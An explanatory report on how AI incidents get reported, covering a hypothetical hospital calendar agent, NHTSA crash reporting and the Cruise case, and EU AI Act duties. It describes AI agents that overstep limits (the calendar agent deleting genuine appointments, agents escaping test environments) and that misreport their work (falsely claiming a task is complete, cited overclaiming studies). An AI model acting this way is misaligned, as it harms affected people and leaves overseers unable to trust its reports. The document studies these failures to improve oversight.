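# Rapid incident reporting by deployed AI systems and their operators

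## What an incident report does and where it can fail

AI incident reporting means telling affected people, authorities or the public when an AI system has caused harm or done something it was not permitted to do. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had comparable reporting systems for decades, but the duty to report AI incidents is recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union required reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws. The duty usually falls on the company whose system went wrong, which often knows little beyond what the system's own records show.

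In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to manage its outpatient calendar. One evening a clerk asks it to delete duplicate bookings, and overnight it also deletes 140 genuine appointments. It then logs that it has removed the duplicates and that the calendar is in order. The morning staff read this entry and get on with their work. Nothing alerts them to the mistake, so patients will discover it when they arrive for their appointments.

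### The terms

The calendar system is an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by browsing sites, running code or editing a database. The company that developed it and put it on the market is the *provider* (called a "developer" in US state laws). The hospital, which runs it, is the *operator* (called a "deployer" in EU law). One company can be both provider and operator, as when an AI laboratory runs its own agents on its own machines.

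An *incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or malfunction contributed to actual harm or to unauthorised action. The deletions count as an incident as soon as they happen because nobody authorised them, and they also cause harm when the first patient misses treatment. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server during a test has also caused an incident, even if no customer has ever used the agent. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. The deletions would have been a near miss if the agent had queued them and a confirmation screen had stopped them.

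Sources disagree on whether an incident requires actual harm. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard". Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. The definition affects the *trigger*, the condition that makes an event reportable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 serious-incident reporting provisions in operation but no binding duty to report a near miss, although under South Korea's guidance for the financial sector, concern that an incident may occur is enough to trigger a report.

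A trigger that requires reports only after harm occurs leaves out most of the data. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But a very low threshold can give the authority more reports than it has time to read.

### What reports are for

A report can serve several purposes, which can conflict over how soon it should be sent and how much detail it should include. If an agent removes patients' scans from a system, for example, the patients need a warning within hours. It only needs to tell them that their scan is no longer in the system and give them a number to call. They don't need to know why the agent removed it, and a mistaken warning would only lead to an unnecessary phone call.

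To prevent a repeat, the provider and every other hospital running the same agent also need to know the software version and the kind of instruction that triggered the deletions, so that someone can switch the function off. For this purpose, a provisional account within a day or so is better than a correct one a month later.

A regulator deciding whether somebody broke the law needs dates, preserved logs and a record of who knew what. It is worth waiting for an accurate account, but somebody must secure the logs immediately, before they are routinely deleted. Learning across companies takes even longer because it requires comparing many events, including near misses. For that comparison, reports need to describe causes in common categories, while the name of the affected organization, such as a hospital, matters little.

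Timing is the easier conflict to fix. The usual answer is the *staged report*, a short early notice followed by fuller reports as the investigation proceeds. The preamble to the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law, explains that swift reporting limits the spread of an incident and in-depth reporting draws lessons from it. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, describes the sequence as an early warning within 24 hours of detection, a formal notification at 72 hours and a final report at one month. The early warning can go out before the impact is clear, and even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. For AI incidents, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reporters mark each entry in an initial report as known, estimated or unknown, which should make it less embarrassing to send one early.

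Staging does not address the other conflict, between learning and punishment. People who expect a fine for what they disclose tend to disclose less, and Wei and Heim found that systems pursuing both goals are rare in practice. Reformers usually cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects the reports and removes identities, and the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received over two million reports since 1975. But a similar system for railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of some 800 companies, so protection from blame is not enough by itself. Some evidence also supports accountability. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10%, possibly by deterring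 careless practice.

A report can also go to the affected party, the authority or the public, and informing one does not inform the others. The hospital could call all 140 patients without ever informing a regulator, or promptly file a confidential report while patients keep arriving for appointments that no longer exist. Publication reaches affected parties the reporter doesn't know about, such as another hospital with unexplained gaps in its calendar. It can also reveal a weakness to attackers, which is a reason to withhold security details until there is a fix.

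In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, the operator will often hear about an incident first, and the provider and the authority will depend on the operator to tell them.

### Where the days go

The delay between an incident and the arrival of a report has four parts. *Detection* ends when a person or monitor notices a sign that something is wrong. *Recognition* ends when the organisation sees that the event counts as an incident and knows whose system caused it. *Decision* ends when someone with authority decides to report, and *delivery* ends when the report reaches a recipient who can act on it. The hospital's case might run as follows, with the deletions on day 0.

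| Part | What ends it | Ends on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A patient arrives for a scan and the desk finds no booking | Day 9 | 9 days |
| Recognition | IT staff trace a run of missing bookings to the agent's overnight job | Day 13 | 4 days |
| Decision | Managers and lawyers agree to report | Day 19 | 6 days |
| Delivery | The notice reaches the regulator and the patients | Day 20 | 1 day |

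A *reporting clock* is the legal time limit for a report. It usually starts when the reporter becomes aware of the event. With a 15-day limit, if awareness means recognition, the clock starts on day 13 and the hospital files eight days early. If awareness means the first puzzled patient, the clock starts on day 9 and the hospital files four days early. Either way, the hospital complies, although the patients have waited 20 days.

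In this case, shortening the reporting deadline would help less than detecting the problem sooner. A deadline of 24 hours from recognition would bring the notice forward six days, to day 14. A script that compared the number of bookings each morning with the night before would have caught the deletions on day 1 and saved eight days, with no change in the law. In general, if detection takes D days, recognition takes another R days and the law allows L days from recognition, a compliant report can arrive as late as D + R + L days after the event. Shortening L does not limit D. Starting the deadline at recognition also discourages monitoring, because an operator that watches its agents closely will face many more deadlines than one that barely looks.

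Recognizing an incident can be harder than it seems, because one missing booking looks like a clerical slip and the pattern appears only when somebody compares several. Someone then has to work out whether the agent, the calendar software or the clerk was at fault, and another company may hold the evidence. If the hospital tells the provider only on day 20, the provider's own reporting period may start only then.

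Public health has a target, the 7-1-7 rule, that does cover detection. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* explains that a country should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the health authorities within one day of detection and complete early response actions within seven days of notification. Timing each stage separately shows where delays occur. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reports a median of six days to detect and zero to notify in five countries. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* found that Thai officials notified 95% of dangerous communicable disease events on time but had detected only 71% on time.

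The date an outbreak began is usually known only in hindsight, and the same will be true of many AI incidents. This makes a detection deadline hard to enforce against a company. A regulator can still measure how long detection took if the reporting form asks for both the date the incident began and the date someone detected it.

### Three levels of failure

All of this assumes that the reporter works properly. A fault in the AI system, the monitoring around it, or the organisation can also cause a report to be missing or wrong.

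The AI system can misstate what it did, as the calendar agent does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents gave developers in real working sessions with records of what the agents had done. It found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that was false or that the records did not support, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test that asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. In 68% of runs, the agents left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the final answer either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files, although nothing in the instructions gave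 the agents a reason to conceal them.

Both studies concern ordinary work, so neither gives the rate at which agents misreport actual harm. They do suggest that operators should not rely on an agent's closing message to alert them to an incident. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) also describes a false message as a false record of the system's state, which people or other software may rely on in later decisions.

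Automated monitoring can miss incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers and customers, not monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Monitors on the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), which teaches staff to ignore them. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and the incidents were mostly slowdowns and failed deployments, not injuries or break-ins. The data also exclude any incidents that both monitors and people missed.

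A second language model used as a monitor may not catch errors in the agent's account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges tended to credit surface signs of completion, such as a long and complicated series of actions, that also accompany false claims of success.

Finally, the organisation can know about an incident but report it late or not at all. The best numbers on this come from hospitals and don't involve AI. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a review by the inspector general of the US health department, checked whether hospitals' own incident systems included harm events that the office had already identified among Medicare patients. Half were missing. In many cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice, which is a failure of recognition rather than concealment.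 A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, followed 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them externally, and they had reported five.

Companies can also use the wording of the conditions that trigger a reporting duty to avoid reporting. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies then stayed quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. When AI agents break out of their test environments, often no reporting duty applies. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an event, which leaves the company much of the decision about what to say and when.

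### What silence is worth

When an operator reports nothing, a regulator cannot tell whether there was no incident, whether nobody noticed one, or whether somebody noticed one and did not report it. The lack of a report is more reassuring when an incident would have been likely to be noticed and reported.

Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of a reportable incident in a given month. If nine in ten such incidents lead to a report, a month without a report lowers the probability that one occurred to about 1%. The hospital figures suggest a much lower reporting rate. If hospitals record half of reportable events, as they did of harm events generally, and pass on a third of those they record, about one in six reaches an authority. (The third comes from a sample of only 15 events, so this estimate is very rough.) At that rate, a month without a report lowers the probability only from 10% to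 about 8.5%. Incidents are also likely to be reported least often where monitoring is poorest, so a lack of reports is the weakest evidence of safety for the operators that most need watching. An operator that improves its monitoring may also appear less safe, because it starts to report incidents it used to miss.

Finding out how many incidents go unreported takes a count from outside the reporting system. The inspector general could tell that hospitals missed half of harm events because the office had a list that did not come from the hospitals' own systems. Aviation has a similar check for wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these strikes reach the regulator's reporting systems, with at least ten other sources supplementing the main one. AI has public incident databases, which draw largely on press coverage and voluntary submissions, but Sidhu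 and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

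## Crash reports from automated cars and the Cruise case

Incidents involving automated cars are harder to overlook than most AI incidents. A collision leaves damage, police records and often a witness, so a regulator can require a report without first establishing whether the software was at fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required such reports since 2021. It brought a case against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, over a report that Cruise submitted on time but that did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian along the road.

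Before 2021, manufacturers sent NHTSA reports of deaths and injuries only once a quarter, and only if somebody had already alleged a defect, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The reports did not identify cars with automated systems. Companies that operated such cars but did not manufacture them did not have to report.

### Which crashes count

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) binds only the companies that the agency names and serves with it. These numbered 106 in May 2026 and included carmakers, makers of automation hardware and software, and operators of driverless fleets. Private owners and drivers have no duty to report.

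The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully attentive. The order applies to both cars on sale and prototypes under test when they are on public roads.

A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A collision between other road users also counts if the automated car's braking or steering contributed to it. The system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed control back to the driver a moment before impact. The current version also counts failed attempts to switch the system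 on.

The company doesn't have to decide what caused the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, explains that the agency wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would make fewer subjective judgement calls. This solves much of the recognition problem that hospitals have, because whether an air bag deployed is a matter of fact.

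The reporting clock starts when the company has "notice" of the crash. Under the order, notice can come from any source and in any form, including the car's own data, a customer complaint, a news article or a lawsuit. Even an allegation the company has not verified is enough. In the hospital calendar example, the clock would start with the first puzzled patient.

However, the order does not specify how much effort companies must make to learn of crashes. If a privately owned car crashes with its Level 2 system on, and the manufacturer receives neither data from the car nor word from the owner, it has no notice of the crash and does not have to report it.

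The report is a web form. Its fields include the vehicle identification number, whether the system was engaged, where the company got its information, the highest alleged severity of injury, the damage, what the car was doing before the crash, whether any air bags deployed and what data is available. A free-text narrative must describe events before, during and after the crash. A company that lacks some of the information at the deadline must send what it has, explain the gaps and fill them in later.

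### From the 2021 rules to the current ones

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

| | Original order (June 2021) | Third amendment (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report within 1 day of notice, update on day 10 | Report within 5 days of notice |
| What makes a crash serious | A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or the involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except that a vehicle must have struck the vulnerable road user, and tow-aways count only for ADS |
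| Less serious ADS crashes | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |
| Later updates | Monthly, after any material new information | Monthly, for serious crashes only, after material changes to any of nine fields |
| Months with nothing to report | Company files a report confirming this | No filing |
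| Several companies responsible for one car | Each company reports | One report is enough, unless another company has materially different information |
| Maximum penalty | $22,992 per violation per day, up to about $115 million for a related series | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) applied to the Cruise crash. It kept the one-day report and the ten-day update for crashes involving a death, a hospital case or a vulnerable road user, but gave companies five days to report a crash that involved only an air bag deployment or a tow.

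NHTSA gives several reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Commenters also argued that the rush made errors more likely. These are good reasons, since an early report helps little if nobody acts on it for days. NHTSA adds that most companies contact it voluntarily right after a particularly noteworthy crash. That is less reassuring, because the company then decides which crashes are noteworthy and what to say about them.

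The end of the monthly "nothing to report" filing has received less attention than the deadlines but may matter more. While the filing was required, a company had to check for crashes and formally state when it had none, and it risked a penalty if that statement was false. Now a month without reports could again mean either that there were no crashes or that the company failed to report them. NHTSA estimates that removing whole categories of filing saved companies 5,639 hours of work a year, but across more than 100 companies that is only about one hour per company per week.

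Dropping duplicate reports has a similar drawback. A carmaker and a fleet operator may hold different logs, and a second report can expose an omission in the first, although NHTSA found that second reports on the same crash added little and sometimes caused confusion. Under the amended rules, a company with materially different information still has to report it, but it can't tell whether its information is different unless it knows what the other company reported.

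The third amendment extended the order for three years from 24 April 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's briefing, notes that people had speculated in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal it. In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Mondaq, a legal news site, had reported that this proposal was due in November 2025.

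Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information unless it carries a valid approval number from the White House budget office. That office last approved the crash reports on 6 March 2023, for three years, and in May 2026 NHTSA was asking it to reinstate the approval. A company that missed a report while the approval was lapsed might argue that it did not have to file one.

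### What Cruise's car did and what Cruise reported

Cruise was carrying passengers around San Francisco in cars with no human driver, so the crash of 2 October 2023 was an incident in a deployed service, not a test. Cruise was both the provider and the operator. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement the agency and Cruise signed in September 2024, describes the crash. A hit-and-run driver in the next lane struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. The car stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

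Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. An incident report written automatically from the car's classification of the crash would also have been wrong.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise filed its one-day report that same day, as the order required, but the narrative left out everything the car did after it first stopped. The ten-day report of 11 October had the same gap. Cruise did not file a version that mentioned the dragging until 3 November, 32 days after the crash.

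Cruise had eight more days to prepare the second report and left out the same facts, so the tight deadline does not explain the omission. On 3 October, before it filed the first report, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the aftermath of the crash. The omission still mattered, because the written report is what NHTSA enters in its database and publishes, and officials who choose which of several thousand crashes to follow up cannot count on having a video of each. NHTSA took the position that Cruise had knowingly left out material information.

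California's regulators had more reason to complain. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. The department said that Cruise had shown it footage that ended at the car's first stop, and that it had learned about the rest from another government agency. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* gives the same version, but Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play it in full and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the dragging. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging because they expected the video to show it.

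On this account, more than 100 people at Cruise knew the most important fact, yet the company failed to tell its regulators clearly. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not think the evidence established an intention to deceive. The firm was working for Cruise, so its findings call for some caution, although its report was critical of the company. Federal prosecutors went further, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

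The omission was discovered because several agencies dealt separately with Cruise and talked to each other. A single regulator that had seen only the first half of the video might have taken much longer to discover it. This is an argument for sending incident reports to more than one authority, despite the extra paperwork.

### What it cost Cruise

Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In the criminal case, it agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. It also agreed to pay $112,500 in a settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The payments total about $2.1 million, which is not a large sum for a subsidiary of General Motors.

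Losing its California permits hurt Cruise more. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. It is hard to separate the effects of the crash from those of Cruise's reporting, but the state cited the missing footage as one of its reasons for suspending the permits.

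NHTSA's settlement also imposed conditions for at least two years. Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash* reports that Cruise had to meet with the agency quarterly. Cruise also had to submit a plan for improving its crash reports, including how they described the automated system's role. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and found four more that needed additional detail about the system and the incident. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and they suggest that Cruise tended to include too little about the software in its narratives.

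Under the 2026 rules, Cruise would have had until 7 October to file its first report and would not have had to file a ten-day update. A company now has to update a report only when it receives materially new or different information. Cruise had known about the dragging from the start, so it could have argued that it had received nothing new. The amended order asks companies to contact NHTSA as soon as possible when they learn that a report contains an error, but this also relies on companies to come forward.

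### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into late crash reports from Tesla. It had noticed numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. It had submitted many of the reports in a single batch. According to NHTSA, Tesla attributed the delay to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had since fixed. The agency set out to determine the cause and extent of the delays, whether any reports were still missing, and whether those it had received were complete.

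If Tesla's explanation is right, this was a technical failure in the reporting channel that could have happened without any manager deciding to withhold reports. A company that learns about crashes from its cars' data will stop learning about them when the data stops arriving, and outsiders will see what looks like a period of safe driving. The monthly "nothing to report" filing would not have helped much, since an employee who checked an incomplete database would have confirmed in good faith that there was nothing new. Comparing the database with repair orders, insurance claims or police records might have revealed the gap.

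Tesla's legal position depends on what counts as notice. If the cars had sent data that nobody at Tesla looked at, Tesla had arguably "received" the information and the reporting period had begun. If the data never left the cars, Tesla had no notice until the data arrived or somebody else told the company about the crash. The order therefore treats two companies with equally poor monitoring differently, depending on whether the data was never sent or was sent but not read.

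NHTSA could spot the delay by comparing the date of each crash with the date of its report. This comparison would not reveal a crash that Tesla never reported.

### What the counts can show

In its May 2026 planning estimates, NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year: 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes (a figure the agency considers high), 5,425 first reports of ADS crashes, and 445 updates. It estimates that each report takes two hours and that the total labour cost is about $2.4 million a year.

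These report counts do not show that robotaxis crash more often than cars with driver assistance. Nearly half of the expected ADS reports, 2,615, are monthly reports of minor crashes, and companies do not have to report minor Level 2 crashes at all. For the more serious crashes that fall under the five-day deadline, more reports are expected for Level 2 (3,704) than for ADS (2,810). These two figures are not quite comparable either, because a tow-away brings a crash under that deadline only for ADS.

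Differences in monitoring also distort the numbers. Robotaxi operators watch their fleets closely and learn of almost every collision, however minor. What the maker of a privately owned car learns depends on the data the car transmits. Suppose that two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. The first receives an automatic message whenever an air bag deploys and learns of 95. The second relies on complaints and lawsuits and learns of 30. In the published data, the first carmaker looks about three times as dangerous as the second, only because it knows about more of its crashes. NHTSA stresses that companies must report crashes they learn of from any source, not just vehicle data, which reduces this gap but cannot eliminate it.

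The general order also does not ask for miles driven, which are needed to compare companies' crash rates. A company with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of 5 per million, and one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles has a rate of 10 per million, so the company with fewer crashes has the worse record. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a programme for normalised comparisons. However, its settlement with Cruise required the company to report the number of vehicles and the miles they drove in each postcode area every 90 days. NHTSA could reasonably ask every robotaxi operator for these figures, since they already have them. This would be harder for Level 2 systems, because the manufacturer would need to know how far its customers drive with the system switched on.

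Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because since June 2025 companies no longer have to report many of the minor collisions in which another vehicle runs into a stationary robotaxi. A drop in ADS reports after that date could come from the rule change alone. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS and vice versa, and it is working with them to correct the records.

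The published reports can also lack the details that would explain a crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA still sees these items and can refuse the request. If they are redacted, an outside researcher may learn that a car hit a cyclist on a dry road but not which software was driving, whether it should have been in use there, or what it did next. Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative. When a company redacts the narrative, a witness who reads the public report cannot point out that kind of omission.

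Despite these limits, the reports are useful for their main purpose. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order, but the agency refused because reports about them had informed numerous investigations. NHTSA can open an investigation once it notices that several crashes look alike, even if it can't calculate a crash rate.

### What a crash trigger leaves to the company

A reporting trigger based on physical events works well because people outside the company can see them too. If a company fails to report a crash that put someone in hospital, the ambulance crew, the police and the patient all know it happened, so failing to report is risky. In the Cruise case, the trigger led to a report within a day.

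Much of the evidence about what the software did is in logs and video that belong to the company, so the report's narrative depends on the company's willingness to describe them fully. NHTSA could require companies to submit the recording with every serious report, which would make it harder to leave things out. But the agency had the Cruise video from the first day and the written reports still went uncorrected for a month, so someone would also have to compare the recordings with the reports. With thousands of serious crashes a year, the agency would need either more staff or a random sample. A sample seems better for measuring how often narratives leave things out, and the prospect of a check should make companies more careful.

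A crash trigger also misses failures that involve no impact. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars about a clear pattern of interference with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. If a patient died because a robotaxi held up an ambulance, the order would not require a report unless there was also a collision.

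Two months earlier, NHTSA had declined to add near misses to the order because of the extra burden. That is understandable, because a robotaxi brakes for something every few minutes and it is not obvious which of these events should count. A blocked ambulance is easier to define, and the agency could make it a separate reporting trigger without requiring reports of every near miss.

Failures of most other AI systems lack the clear signs that a regulator can use to define a reportable car crash, such as a deployed air bag, a tow truck or a police record. A law that covers an AI agent deleting hospital appointments, for example, has to describe the harm in general terms, and someone at the company has to decide whether the event fits that description.

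## The European Union's reporting duties

The EU's AI Act covers almost every kind of AI, so it describes reportable harm in general terms and leaves companies to decide whether an event fits. It contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to report to the AI Office within the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Article 73 duty has barely begun to operate, but the Article 55 duty has already led to a dispute over incidents that happened while companies were testing models they had not yet released to customers.

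### High-risk systems

Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a *serious incident*. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
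- serious harm to property or the environment

Near misses do not count, because one of the listed outcomes must have occurred. The word "indirectly" broadens the definition. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the harm even though a human made the decision. Other terms are vague, and DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the Act for leaving many of them undefined. For example, if an AI system cuts off part of a power grid and engineers restore it six hours later, the provider could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible.

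The hospital calendar from the earlier example would probably not be covered. In healthcare, the Act's list of high-risk uses mainly concerns deciding who is eligible for care and which emergency patients to treat first, and a booking calendar does neither. Even if it were on the list, the provider would have to report the deletion of 140 appointments only if a patient came to serious harm because of a missed appointment, which might take months to become apparent.

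*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was part of a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of individuals' rights that affects several EU countries. The provider can submit an incomplete report first and a complete one later, but the article sets no deadline for the complete one.

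These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The outer limits are supposed to catch providers that investigate slowly, but the definition of a serious incident weakens them, because it covers only incidents that an AI system led to. A provider that knows a patient has died, but not that its software contributed, can argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident and that the 10 days start only when it recognises the link.

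The Act also requires operators, which it calls deployers, to report serious incidents. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73 requires the deployer to file the report itself within the same time limits. A hospital whose software supplier has gone bankrupt therefore still has to report. The Act does not specify how long the hospital must keep trying to reach a supplier that doesn't answer.

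Article 73 is less clear about what happens when the deployer is slow to tell the provider about an incident. It counts the days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This could mean that the provider's deadline runs from when the deployer finds out, in which case the provider could miss it before hearing about the incident. It could also mean that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer is the one reporting. The second reading is fairer to providers, but the time a deployer takes to tell the provider would then not count against either deadline.

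After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This preserves evidence and gives a provider that wants to install a fix a reason to report quickly. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident. For AI in medical devices, and in some sectors where EU law already requires equivalent reports, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

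### Why few of these reports exist yet

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU brought into force the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postpones much of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. In September, artificialintelligenceact.eu still showed the original date for Article 73.

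Article 73 may formally apply already, because it is not in the same chapter as the high-risk requirements, but this makes little practical difference. The article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until December 2027, a provider can probably say that it has no high-risk system and therefore nothing to report. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is also postponed. Systems already on the market by the new dates may stay outside the rules for longer, since the Act generally covers them only after a significant change in their design.

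The Commission is also late with its guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025. The consultation notice, *AI Act* (European Commission, 2025), invited comments until 7 November. The Commission still presented the guidance as a draft on its website in May 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, the Commission has time to improve the draft.

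One improvement would be to cover incidents that involve several AI systems. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that an incident consists of one system failing once and causing one harm. If two hospitals' booking agents each cancel the same patient's appointment on the assumption that the other hospital has taken over, neither agent has malfunctioned on its own, and each provider could reasonably think that the other should report the incident.

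### Models with systemic risk

The second duty, which is in force, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires the providers of these models to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.

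The Act gives no number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its Commitment 9 sets these limits for the first report:

| What the model led to | Limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
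| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible is enough to require a report. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within the next 60 days. The limits match those in Article 73, except for the five-day category.

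The five-day reporting period starts when the AI company becomes aware that its model was involved. A hacked firm could therefore spend a week investigating the intruder before the period starts, because neither company yet knows whose agent it was. The Code partly addresses this by asking companies to monitor their models after release. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that one method the Code suggests is watching public forums, social media and software repositories. Companies may choose other methods, but the Code still goes further than the US crash-reporting order, which doesn't ask carmakers to look for crashes.

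Signatories to the Code also recognise that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". The clause is meant to reassure companies that are unsure whether an event qualifies. It offers much less protection than the US aviation system, in which the regulator generally cannot use reports for enforcement. The clause does not stop the Commission from following up a report with requests for more documents and opening a case based on what it finds.

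Hennis also notes that the Code refers to near misses in three places, although the Act never mentions them. After a near miss, a company may have to reconsider its safety framework or update its account of a model's risks. It does not have to report each near miss to the AI Office, so the Office may learn of one only through these documents, if at all.

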